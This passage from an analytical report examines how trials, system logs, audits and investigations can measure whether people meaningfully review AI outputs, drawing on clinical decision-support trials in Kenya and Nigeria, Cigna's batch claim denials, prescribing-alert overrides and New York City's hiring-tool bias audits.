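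Penda could test the two explanations by switching the AI group to shadow mode for a few weeks. Without the warnings, clinicians' decisions should stay better if they had learned, but the left-in-red rate should climb back towards 40% if they had only been obeying. Neither result would show whether clinicians could recognise a wrong warning.

### A randomised trial that judged the responses

A later trial at Penda came closer to testing this. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range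 for that estimate ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better than the control group's. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

The trial began four days after the earlier rollout ended. Some clinicians in the control group had presumably used the tool before, and anything they had learned from it would have made the two groups more alike.

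An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. It then judged whether each clinician's response was justified:

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

This is a better measure than the left-in-red rate because a clinician can be right to refuse. But most of the advice was good, so a clinician who obeyed every alert without reading the case would have scored far higher than the real clinicians, whose responses the panel considered justified only 28.4% of the time. The informative cases are the 42 alerts that the panel rated at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, because refusing those is evidence of judgment. That is fewer than one for each of the 52 clinicians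 who had the tool.

The panel's verdicts also depend on what clinicians wrote down. A clinician may have ignored advice to order a test because the patient could not afford it, and may not have recorded that reason.

### Care plans before and after advice

A study in Kano, Nigeria, shows how much it can matter whether the person judging a decision has met the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 health workers examined 660 patients. For each patient, they wrote a care plan, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the patient, and later assessed both plans without being told which was which. The researchers therefore had a first judgment, the advice and a final judgment for every patient.

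The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases and their diagnoses in 41%. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, so they were not approving everything. But they were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that would bring their plan closer to the doctor's. In 95% of visits they said the feedback helped them provide better care, and in 0.5% they reported an error in it.

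The doctors who had met the patients found something wrong with 64% of the original plans and saw little or no improvement in the revised ones. Academic doctors who reviewed the records of 59 patients found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the originals, whereas for the same patients, the doctors who had met them found a difference of only 4 points. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right, but the disagreement is a reason for caution about the Penda results, which also relied on reviews of records.

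Abaluck and colleagues' working paper has not been peer reviewed. The health workers also knew that their plans would not affect treatment, so they may have accepted advice more freely than they would have if patients had depended on it.

### Patients deciding about knee surgery

Whether to replace a worn knee depends partly on how much pain and risk the patient is willing to accept, so a trial has to consider the patient's participation as well as the clinician's. *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 129 patients with advanced osteoarthritis at a clinic in Texas. All received educational material. A randomly chosen group also answered questions about their preferences and received a report with an algorithm's estimates of how likely surgery was to help or harm them. Their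 surgeon received the same report and discussed it with them.

The group repeated the trial with 201 patients and reported the results in *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (2025). In each cell below, the first figure is for patients with the full decision aid and the second is for those with education only.

| Outcome | 2021 trial | 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
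| Decision quality score | 68.9 / 48.8 | 84.4 / 71.4 |
| Patients who gave less than the top rating for shared decision-making | 12% / 47% | 32% / 41%* |
| Minutes with the surgeon | 27.1 / 24.9* | 24.0 / 22.5* |
| Patients who had a knee replacement | 23% / 12%* | 25% / 15%* |

\* Not a statistically significant difference.

The decision quality score reflects whether patients said the surgeon had discussed the options with them and asked what they wanted. If the researchers had recorded only consultation time and operations, they would have found no significant effect in either trial. They also checked whether patients eventually received the treatment they preferred. In 2025, 91% did with the full aid and 76% without it, which is evidence that patients' preferences influenced their treatment. These outcomes are a good model for other trials because they measure participation separately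 from speed.

The results are weaker evidence about AI because the control group had neither the predictions nor the questions about preferences, and the questions alone might have improved the conversation. A third group with the questions but no predictions would settle this. Given one patient who benefited from surgery and one who did not, the 2025 version of the algorithm would rank them correctly only about 77% of the time. Neither trial tested whether patients or surgeons noticed when a prediction was wrong.

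The difference in knee health between groups in the 2025 trial was surprisingly large. After six to nine months, scores averaged 69.5 out of 100 with the full aid and 47.0 with education only, although the groups had started out nearly equal and their rates of surgery did not differ significantly. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients with the full aid were more engaged and kept to their treatment plans, but they did not test this explanation.

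### What the trials counted

The table sorts the main outcomes of these trials. It lists whether clinicians followed an alert under compliance because that outcome shows only that they did what the tool advised.

| Trial | Speed | Accuracy and health | Compliance | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Reading workload | Cancers detected, false positives, interval cancers | None | None |
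| Penda, 2025 | Length of visit | Errors in records, patients' recovery | Visits left in red | Indirect: fewer red first responses |
| Penda, 2026 | Length of consultation | Treatment failure, quality of notes | Red alerts followed | Whether the response was justified |
| Kano | None | Errors found by doctors, laboratory results | Recommendations followed | Changes from the first plan, and whether they followed the better advice |
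| Knee surgery | Length of consultation | Knee health | None | Decision quality, shared decision-making, preferred treatment received |

*A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing such outcomes. A hospital rates its use of a tool from 1 to 5 on the complexity of the data, the severity of the disease, the complexity of the clinical question and the AI's degree of involvement. A rating of 4 or 5 makes certain measurements mandatory. A sepsis warning, for example, scores 5 for severity and 4 for AI involvement, so the hospital would have to track patient safety and overrides, among other things.

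The hospital then records whether each patient was eligible, whether the tool was working, what the clinician saw, what they did and what happened to the patient. These records help distinguish a clinician who ignored a warning from one who never received it. At Penda, managers had to watch clinicians at work to discover that the tool was often responding too slowly.

The framework has six groups of outcomes: clinical, operational, economic, patient and clinician experience, learning and governance, and equity. It adds guardrails, three of which bear directly on participation:

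- For alert burden, the hospital decides in advance how many alerts a clinician should receive per shift and how many should lead to action. If alerts increase without a matching increase in action, it reviews the tool.
- For overrides, it compares specialties, wards, roles and levels of seniority. If senior doctors override most alerts and junior doctors accept most of them, the alerts may be too unspecific or the junior doctors may need training.
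- For anchoring, the tendency to stick to the first suggestion, it can ask for possible diagnoses before showing the AI's, have a second reader work without the AI, or vary at random when explanations appear.

Participation is not one of the six groups, and the first two guardrails count responses without checking whether they were right. The balance of alerts and actions looks worse if a nurse correctly dismisses false sepsis warnings and better if the nurse calls the doctor about every warning. The anchoring guardrail is more useful because it can show what clinicians would have decided without the AI. Nobody has yet tested the framework in practice, and two of its four authors work for a company that develops diagnostic software.

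### Cheap additions and the limits of randomisation

Some trials have already collected most of the data needed to measure participation. AI Consult responds after a clinician has filled in a field, so Penda's records can show the diagnosis both before the warning and at the end of the visit. This gives researchers the clinician's first judgment without having to ask for it. Doctors who are already rating records could assess both versions in random order, and the researchers could count how often a warning turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one, or the reverse. The extra ratings would be the main additional work. Clinicians who expect a check may enter a less careful first diagnosis, so the researchers should compare these entries with diagnoses made in shadow mode.

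Trials of tools that affect patients' choices could also record whether each patient received the treatment they preferred. Researchers would only need to ask each patient one question about their preference and later check the record for the treatment they received.

Randomisation is less helpful for comparing clinicians' responses when the AI changes which cases they are warned about. Suppose 45 of 100 visits at first produce a red warning. In 30 of them, the clinician has left out something simple and corrects the omission when warned. In the other 15, the diagnosis is difficult and the clinician leaves it unchanged. The clinician therefore resolves 67% of the warnings. After learning to avoid ten of the omissions, the clinician gets 35 warnings and resolves 20, or 57%. The response rate has fallen even though the clinician makes fewer mistakes and handles the remaining warnings as before.

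MASAI has a similar difficulty. Randomly assigning women gives a fair estimate of the whole arrangement's effect, but it cannot separate the effect of sorting the examinations from the effect of advising the radiologists. Researchers also cannot measure the value of a second reader by comparing examinations read once with those read twice, because the software assigned the riskier ones to double reading.

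A second randomisation could separate these effects. After the software had assigned one or two readers to each examination, the researchers could randomly show or hide its advice, so that both groups of radiologists read the same mix of examinations. This would measure the advice's influence, but cancers with low scores might still be too rare to show how well radiologists catch cancers the software misses. If screening finds 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and about 13% of them have low scores, 2,500 low-scored examinations would contain only about two cancers. Measuring how often each radiologist catches these cancers would therefore require a very large trial or test cases with known answers.

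## Records from systems in use

Most organisations will never run a trial that large, but their software already records thousands of ordinary decisions. A typical log includes when a case opened and closed, which screens the reviewer visited, whether the reviewer accepted or changed the output, any reason they gave, and sometimes what later happened to the affected person. These records are cheap to collect and describe real decisions that affect people. But organisations mostly keep them for other purposes, so each entry is at best an indirect sign that someone assessed the case.

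A trace of review in a system's records is a less reliable measure of participation if a reviewer could easily leave it without assessing the case, or could assess the case without leaving it.

| Trace | How it can appear without an assessment | Why it may be missing after an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Long time on the case | The file stays open while the reviewer does something else | The nurse has just examined the patient and answers at once |
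| Screens opened | The reviewer clicks through without reading | The reviewer asks a colleague or reads a paper file |
| Override | The reviewer dismisses every alert | The reviewer agrees with the output |
| Recorded reason | The reviewer picks the first item on a menu | The software does not ask for a reason |
| Good outcome | A correct output goes through unread | The patient does badly despite a careful decision |

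### Doctors who dismiss most alerts

Much of the evidence on overrides comes from electronic prescribing, where software warns doctors about problems such as drug allergies and interactions. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite an earlier review that put the share at 49–96%. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found nearly the same range in 23 studies, 46.2–96.2%. These alerts usually follow fixed rules, so the percentages don't predict how often doctors will override newer AI systems, but override rates are equally hard to interpret for both.

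Many of the 23 studies also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. Typically, a pharmacist or doctor compared the prescriber's reason with the patient's record and with guidelines. The results varied enormously, even for the same type of alert:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
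| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risks for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Two of the studies, both in intensive care, show that the override rate is a poor measure of whether doctors override alerts appropriately. In one, doctors overrode about 87% of drug-interaction alerts, and the researchers judged none of those overrides appropriate. In the other, doctors overrode about 92%, and 82% of the overrides were judged appropriate. The studies may have covered different interactions or applied different standards, but the override rates alone don't indicate which group of doctors was doing better.

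Doctors can judge alerts poorly even when a high share of their overrides are appropriate. Suppose they receive 1,000 alerts and override 900, and 720 of those overrides (80%) are appropriate. Of the 100 alerts they accept, 90 are useful. They have therefore overridden 180 of the 270 useful alerts. If they had dismissed all 1,000 unread, 73% of their overrides would still have been appropriate. Poly and colleagues report how often overrides were appropriate but not how often acceptances were, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether the doctors did much better than they would have by dismissing every alert unread.

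The hospital in this example could lower its override rate without anyone paying more attention. If it switched off 500 useless alerts that doctors had always dismissed, they would override 400 of the remaining 500, or 80% instead of 90%. Fewer interruptions are a good reason to switch those alerts off, but doctors would still ignore the same 180 useful alerts.

Researchers also define overrides differently. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) examined 2.7 million alerts at a hospital in Seoul, where a warning appears as a line of text beneath the prescription and doctors don't have to respond. For drug interactions, the study counted an override whenever the doctor kept both drugs, whether the doctor never noticed the warning or read it and decided to monitor the patient. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons for overrides in Poly and colleagues'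 review, and alerts sometimes recommend monitoring, so the Seoul definition can count a doctor who followed an alert's advice as having overridden it.

Ancker and colleagues had a similar problem with reminders about preventive care. They counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the linked set of orders. A clinician who ordered the flu vaccine by another route would count as having ignored the reminder.

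The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because they receive too many. Ancker and colleagues tested this in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference to acceptance.

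This pattern could reflect either fatigue or good judgment by clinicians, because a repeated reminder often contains nothing new. The Seoul data are ambiguous in the same way. Doctors overrode 61.9% of alerts overall, and the rate began to rise more steeply after about a year. Cha and colleagues had no record of the doctors' reasons, so they could not tell whether the doctors had stopped reading the warnings or had learned which ones were useless.

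A higher acceptance rate is also ambiguous. In New York, nurse practitioners accepted about 0.9% of drug alerts and doctors about 0.2%. The nurse practitioners may have considered the alerts more carefully or been more willing to defer to them.

Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, warn managers against relying on a single override rate. They note that a nurse may override an alert because it is a duplicate, arrives at the wrong moment or concerns a known exception. They recommend also tracking how many alerts each role receives, how many call for action, how quickly staff respond, why they override and whether patients come to harm. This advice comes from a narrative review and is not a tested method, but following it would separate several explanations that the override rate combines.

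Of these measures, the reason recorded for an override is the best evidence of what the reviewer was thinking, if someone can check it. When a doctor selects "will monitor", the hospital can see whether the blood test followed. "Benefit outweighs risk" is harder to check because it could apply to almost any prescription. An auditor should therefore compare a sample of the reasons with the patients' files instead of counting how many overrides have one.

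### Denials signed in 1.2 seconds

Time stamps can provide stronger evidence than overrides, especially when review times are extremely short. In many American states, a health insurer's doctor must review a claim before the insurer can deny it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, conducted these reviews for certain tests and procedures.

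Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system used a list of the diagnoses for which the company would cover each test. It flagged claims whose diagnosis was not on the list, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

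The number of cases is strong evidence of inadequate review even without the time stamps. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Over forty eight-hour working days with no other duties, the doctor would have had 9.5 seconds per claim. Former employees also told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records when they signed. Without those records, more time would not have helped them assess a claim.

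Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

One patient's appeal shows that a fuller review does not guarantee a sound decision. Cigna refused to pay for a blood test that confirmed the patient's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Citing the patient's history is much better evidence of activity than a batch signature, but the reasoning was poor because the patient could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. An independent reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

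Patients sued Cigna in California, where the company argued that its doctors had made the decisions because they used the system. The judge rejected this argument in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of that promise. But he was deciding only whether this part of the case could continue, so he took the patients' allegations about the review process as true.

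Company records also determined who could sue over the system. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produced a separate letter and that no such letter existed for three of the six plaintiffs. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge dismissed their claims about PxDx. People who suspect that nobody reviewed their case can seldom see the log that would confirm it.

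The court has not yet decided what Cigna's doctors did. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 24 August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and lawyers were still questioning witnesses. The trial date is 30 November 2027.

### Laws that require a doctor to review denials

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) prohibits batch denials by requiring an insurer's medical director to review each denial on medical grounds individually. According to the legislature's summary (2025), the director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The rules also cover refusals to authorise treatment in advance. They took effect on 1 July 2026, as reported in *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) by the Arizona Medical Association, which had proposed the law.

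Other states are following with laws that require human oversight of denials, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed laws on insurers' use of AI this year, bringing the total to more than a dozen. Some of the new laws are not yet in force, and Illinois's does not take effect until 2028.

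A regulator can use logs to enforce the duty to review each case individually. If 50 denials have the same time stamp, the doctor almost certainly did not review them one by one. Independent judgment is much harder to verify. An insurer could redesign its software to show one denial at a time, each with its own button, and doctors could still approve them all without thinking. The log would then look as if they had reviewed each case.

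Reporting duties can have the same weakness. According to the American Medical Association, Maryland requires quarterly reports to its Insurance Commissioner on whether AI or other software was used in adverse decisions. These reports can show where insurers use these tools, but not what the doctors contributed. A regulator could learn more by also asking how long reviews took, how many proposed denials the doctors changed, and how many final denials an independent reviewer reversed.

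### When review time is good evidence

A short review time is strong evidence that no review took place if nobody could take in the relevant information that quickly and the reviewer had no other opportunity to do so. The Cigna figures appear to meet both conditions. But a nurse who answers a sepsis warning in two seconds may have spent the past ten minutes at the patient's bedside, and so may already have the relevant information. An auditor should therefore find out what the recorded time covers and what the reviewer already knew when it started.

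How to interpret a review time between a few seconds and a few minutes depends on the case. Cigna's internal dashboards from early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes for requests to authorise treatment in advance, according to an article by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, republished by PNHP, a group of American doctors that campaigns for public health insurance. Day, a former medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do the cases in that time, "Not if you want to do a good job". Four minutes may be enough for a routine scan but not for a patient with a long and complicated history.

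An organisation can estimate a minimum review time by asking experienced reviewers to assess a sample of cases properly and recording their fastest times for each type of case. It should compare individual reviews with that minimum, because an average can hide very short reviews. If a doctor spends 30 seconds on 80% of the requests and 18 minutes on the rest, the average is four minutes. The doctor may be sorting the cases sensibly or may be skipping most of them, and an auditor would have to examine some of the 30-second cases to find out.

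A long review time is weak evidence of careful review by itself. The file may have been open while the reviewer answered the phone, searched for a missing document or waited for a slow computer. A reviewer can also study a case at length and still defer to the tool, as the mammography experiments showed. Review times are somewhat more informative when compared with the amount of material in each case. A reviewer who spends 90 seconds on both a two-page file and a 60-page one is probably not reading both, although a good summary of the longer file could explain the equal times.

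Reviewers can also easily manipulate review time once they know managers are watching it. If an insurer requires at least three minutes per denial, a doctor can open several files at once and leave them open until the time has passed. A minimum time is therefore more useful for finding suspicious cases than for setting staff targets.

### Records from public authorities

Public authorities have also recorded how often officials depart from a system's advice. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Their reasons for leaving it unchanged included lack of time and fear of how supervisors would react. Poland ended the scheme in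 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis.

Those reasons make the low rate more informative. A clerk who has no time to think, or who expects trouble for disagreeing, lacks a real opportunity to participate. But the rate may not count all participation. A clerk who disagreed with the profile they expected the software to produce could have influenced it by how they entered the person's answers, before there was anything to override.

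The EDPS noted that Spanish police followed VioGén, the system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a judicial review had examined the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed, and that the system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Those 55 ratings deserve close examination, but they don't show how often officers missed a danger they could have recognised, because that depends on what each officer knew at the time. They also don't show how accurate the ratings were overall, because the review covered only women who had died.

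A fault in a child-welfare system produced much better evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. For a time, the system miscalculated some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared both sets with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

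This accident worked much like a test with seeded errors, but during real work. The comparison is more informative than the Polish or Spanish rate because it covers the same workers' behaviour with correct and incorrect scores. It is good evidence that they were using information other than the displayed number. But the corrected score was still only a prediction, so the study does not establish how often the workers made the right decision for the child. Many reviewers also have less information than these workers, who knew what the caller had said and could consult the family's records.

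Other organisations could look for similar accidents in their own records. Software updates, missing data and broken connections sometimes produce wrong outputs for a few days before anyone notices. An organisation can later recalculate the correct outputs and check whether staff behaved differently when the outputs were wrong, but only if it kept the outputs staff saw instead of overwriting them when it fixed the fault.

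### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers who study logs usually have to judge decisions by what happened afterwards, but often the decision itself determines whether anyone can observe the outcome. This is called the selective-labels problem. For example, a court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant beforehand.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants and detaining 20. The judge overrides it by releasing 10 of the 20 and detaining 10 of the 80. If three of the 10 defendants released by override fail to return, a researcher has some basis for assessing those releases. The log contains no comparable outcome for the 10 detained by override. A success rate based only on released defendants would leave out half of the judge's overrides, including every unnecessary detention among them.

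*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the missing outcomes in an American bail system. Cases were assigned to judges in a way that was close to random, so different judges saw similar groups of defendants. Lenient judges released some kinds of defendant whom strict judges detained, and the researchers used the outcomes of these releases to estimate what would have happened if the detained defendants had been released. The estimate extrapolates from one judge's cases to another's, so it is less certain than an observed outcome, but it takes the missing cases into account.

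They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it. These judges seemed to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events. A court that looked only at the average would conclude that overrides were harmful and might remove the discretion of the few judges who used it well. But as with Team B in the earlier example, poor results do not show how carefully the weaker judges considered each case.

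The same gap affects hiring, as described earlier, and insurance. ProPublica reports that Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of 300,000 denials would go unappealed, so a low number of reversals would be weak evidence that the denials were right. An organisation can fill part of the gap by sending a random sample of unappealed denials or rejections to an independent reviewer, who will at least find the errors visible in the file.

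Outcomes can mislead even when they are available, because acting on a prediction may change the result. If police protect a woman whom VioGén rates at high risk and no further violence follows, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. The same problem arises when a patient treated early for sepsis recovers. Counting such cases as false alarms would penalise reviewers for responding well.

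### Skill and output over time

Long-running records can also show whether people lose the ability to work without the system. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel but still performed some colonoscopies without it. The study compares unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

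The study measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth of a type that can become cancer. In examinations done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% of 795 before AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work without AI.

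Critics have pointed out that something other than lost skill could explain the drop. The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of colonoscopies, with or without AI, nearly doubled after the introduction, from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have missed more growths because they were busier or more tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill developed over thousands of examinations. The doctors might instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse.

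The result is a good reason to monitor unaided performance but weak evidence about how quickly skills decline. A hospital could improve on the study by each month randomly choosing some examinations for doctors to perform without AI, and recording workload and patients' risk. If detection fell while workload and risk stayed steady, loss of skill would be a more convincing explanation. The hospital would also have to consider whether withholding the AI was fair to those patients.

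An override rate would not reliably detect such a decline. A doctor who has become worse at finding growths may still dismiss the AI's obvious false alarms as often as before. The doctor would miss more of the growths that the AI also misses, and in those cases there is no AI output to override.

In software development, records of quality similarly can't show how reviewers handled a rise in output. He and colleagues reported in July 2026 that code output had doubled while the rates at which proposed changes were accepted into the shared code (merges) and later removed (reverts) stayed flat. The flat rates could mean that reviewers kept up with the extra work and maintained their standards, or that they approved twice as much code by looking at each change half as carefully.

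The revert rate seems to favour the first explanation, but developers revert a change only when they notice a problem and consider it serious enough. They may fix a smaller fault with another change, and a security weakness can remain undetected for years. Review hours would help distinguish the explanations. If twice as many changes passed through the same number of hours, each received half as much review time on average, though better tools might have made the checking faster. A company could then ask experienced developers to re-examine a random sample of changes accepted before and after the increase, without telling them which period each came from, and compare how many faults the original reviewers missed in each period.

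## What workplace audits and investigations reveal

Regulators and auditors can learn things that logs don't record. They can ask managers how they work, watch the software in use and redo some of the organisation's decisions themselves. How much they learn depends on how they choose the cases and whether they test what people did or only what the rules required.

### How the ICO examined hiring

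The ICO gathered evidence for its recruitment inquiry from March 2025 to January 2026. Its staff found employers by searching the web and reading customer case studies on the websites of more than ten companies that sell recruitment tools. They then checked employers' privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions, and chose a mix of sectors, tools and hiring stages. The ICO's *Introduction* to the findings says 16 of the 37 employers met officials by video and the other 21 answered by email. Employers supplied risk assessments and records of how they used personal data, and some demonstrated their tools from both the applicant's and the employer's side.

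Taking part in the work behind the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* was voluntary, and the paper describes that work as "not an audit or investigation". A demonstration shows what a manager can open, but not what they actually open when 400 applications are waiting. The ICO's conclusions about everyday practice are therefore partly inferred and cautiously worded.

Most employers said they used the tools for decision support. Their managers looked at scores on a dashboard and manually selected which applicants went forward. The employers considered this meaningful involvement, but the ICO found that they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants. High-scoring applicants got a real review, as in the red, amber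 and green example described earlier.

The ICO judged that 16 of the 37 employers it contacted (43%) were likely to be automating decisions, and all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations. The percentage can't be generalised to all British employers because the ICO had looked for companies likely to use such tools. The true number among the 37 could be higher, since the employers had a reason to describe their practices favourably.

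In government research cited by the ICO, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. That research covers all uses of AI, and an employer that reads only high-scoring applications could truthfully say it checks outputs. In a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

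### Why each outcome needs its own figure

An average can hide the pattern that the ICO found. Suppose a manager handles 1,000 applications and reads the file of everyone who goes forward:

| Score | Applicants | Files read | Share read | Applicants who go forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 100 | 95 | 95% | 60 |
| Amber | 200 | 100 | 50% | 20 |
| Red | 700 | 35 | 5% | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 230 | 23% | 80 |

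The manager read 150 of the 920 rejected applicants' files, or 16%, but an auditor who sampled only the interview list would conclude that the manager reads every file. The overall figure of 23% is also misleading, because the manager read a much larger share of the files for applicants with green scores than for those with red ones.

Catch rates have the same problem. Suppose the tool wrongly gives ten applicants a green score and ten others a red one, and the manager corrects eight of the wrong greens but none of the wrong reds. The catch rate is 40% overall but zero for the applicants the tool wrongly marked down. These applicants also have the most to lose, because an interviewer may still notice a weak applicant who got through but won't meet a good one the manager rejected.

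An organisation should report participation separately for each kind of AI output and each final decision. In a hospital, this means checking cases where no warning appeared as well as cases where one did. A good average level of participation across them would not satisfy the ICO's criteria.

### What New York's bias audits measure

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using some hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

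The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the calculation:

- Selection rate = people in a group whom the tool advances ÷ all people in the group whom it assesses
- Scoring rate = people in a group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ all people in the group whom it scores
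- Impact ratio = a group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio below 0.8 and still comply.

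Missing data can make the ratio very uncertain. Suppose the same tool also assessed 50 people who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150 and the impact ratio would be 0.53. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues applied this extreme assumption to 116 published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the people with missing data resembled the rest.

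They also found that employers often published results from data pooled across several companies, so readers could not tell how much of the data was the employer's own. Some auditors used invented test data, and in at least one case a random-number function had produced the scores. Another weakness is that the scoring rate uses the median as its dividing line, while an employer may reject everyone outside the top tenth, where the differences between groups may be larger or smaller.

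Even an excellent bias audit would provide almost no information about human judgment, because its figures describe the tool's outputs. An employer that reads every application and one that rejects all low scorers without reading their applications could publish the same pooled audit. The summary is evidence that an auditor did some calculations, so it measures formal compliance.

An auditor could learn more by calculating the impact ratio again after the managers had decided. If the managers invited 45 of the 100 men and 42 of the 100 women, the ratio would rise from 0.8 to 0.93. This would show that they had changed some outcomes, though not whether they had chosen better applicants. An unchanged ratio wouldn't show whether they had changed any outcomes, because they could replace ten of the men with ten other men without affecting it.

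### When nobody can tell who has complied

Local Law 144 covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC’s AI bias audit law* points out that employers can avoid the law by making sure managers play the predominant role. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties depending on how much influence they give it, and an employer has a reason to claim more human judgment than its managers exercise.

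Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how this discretion affects the public evidence. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

These low numbers do not prove that most employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance," in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot identify those that don't. Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had published an audit but stated that it believed the law did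 not cover its tool.

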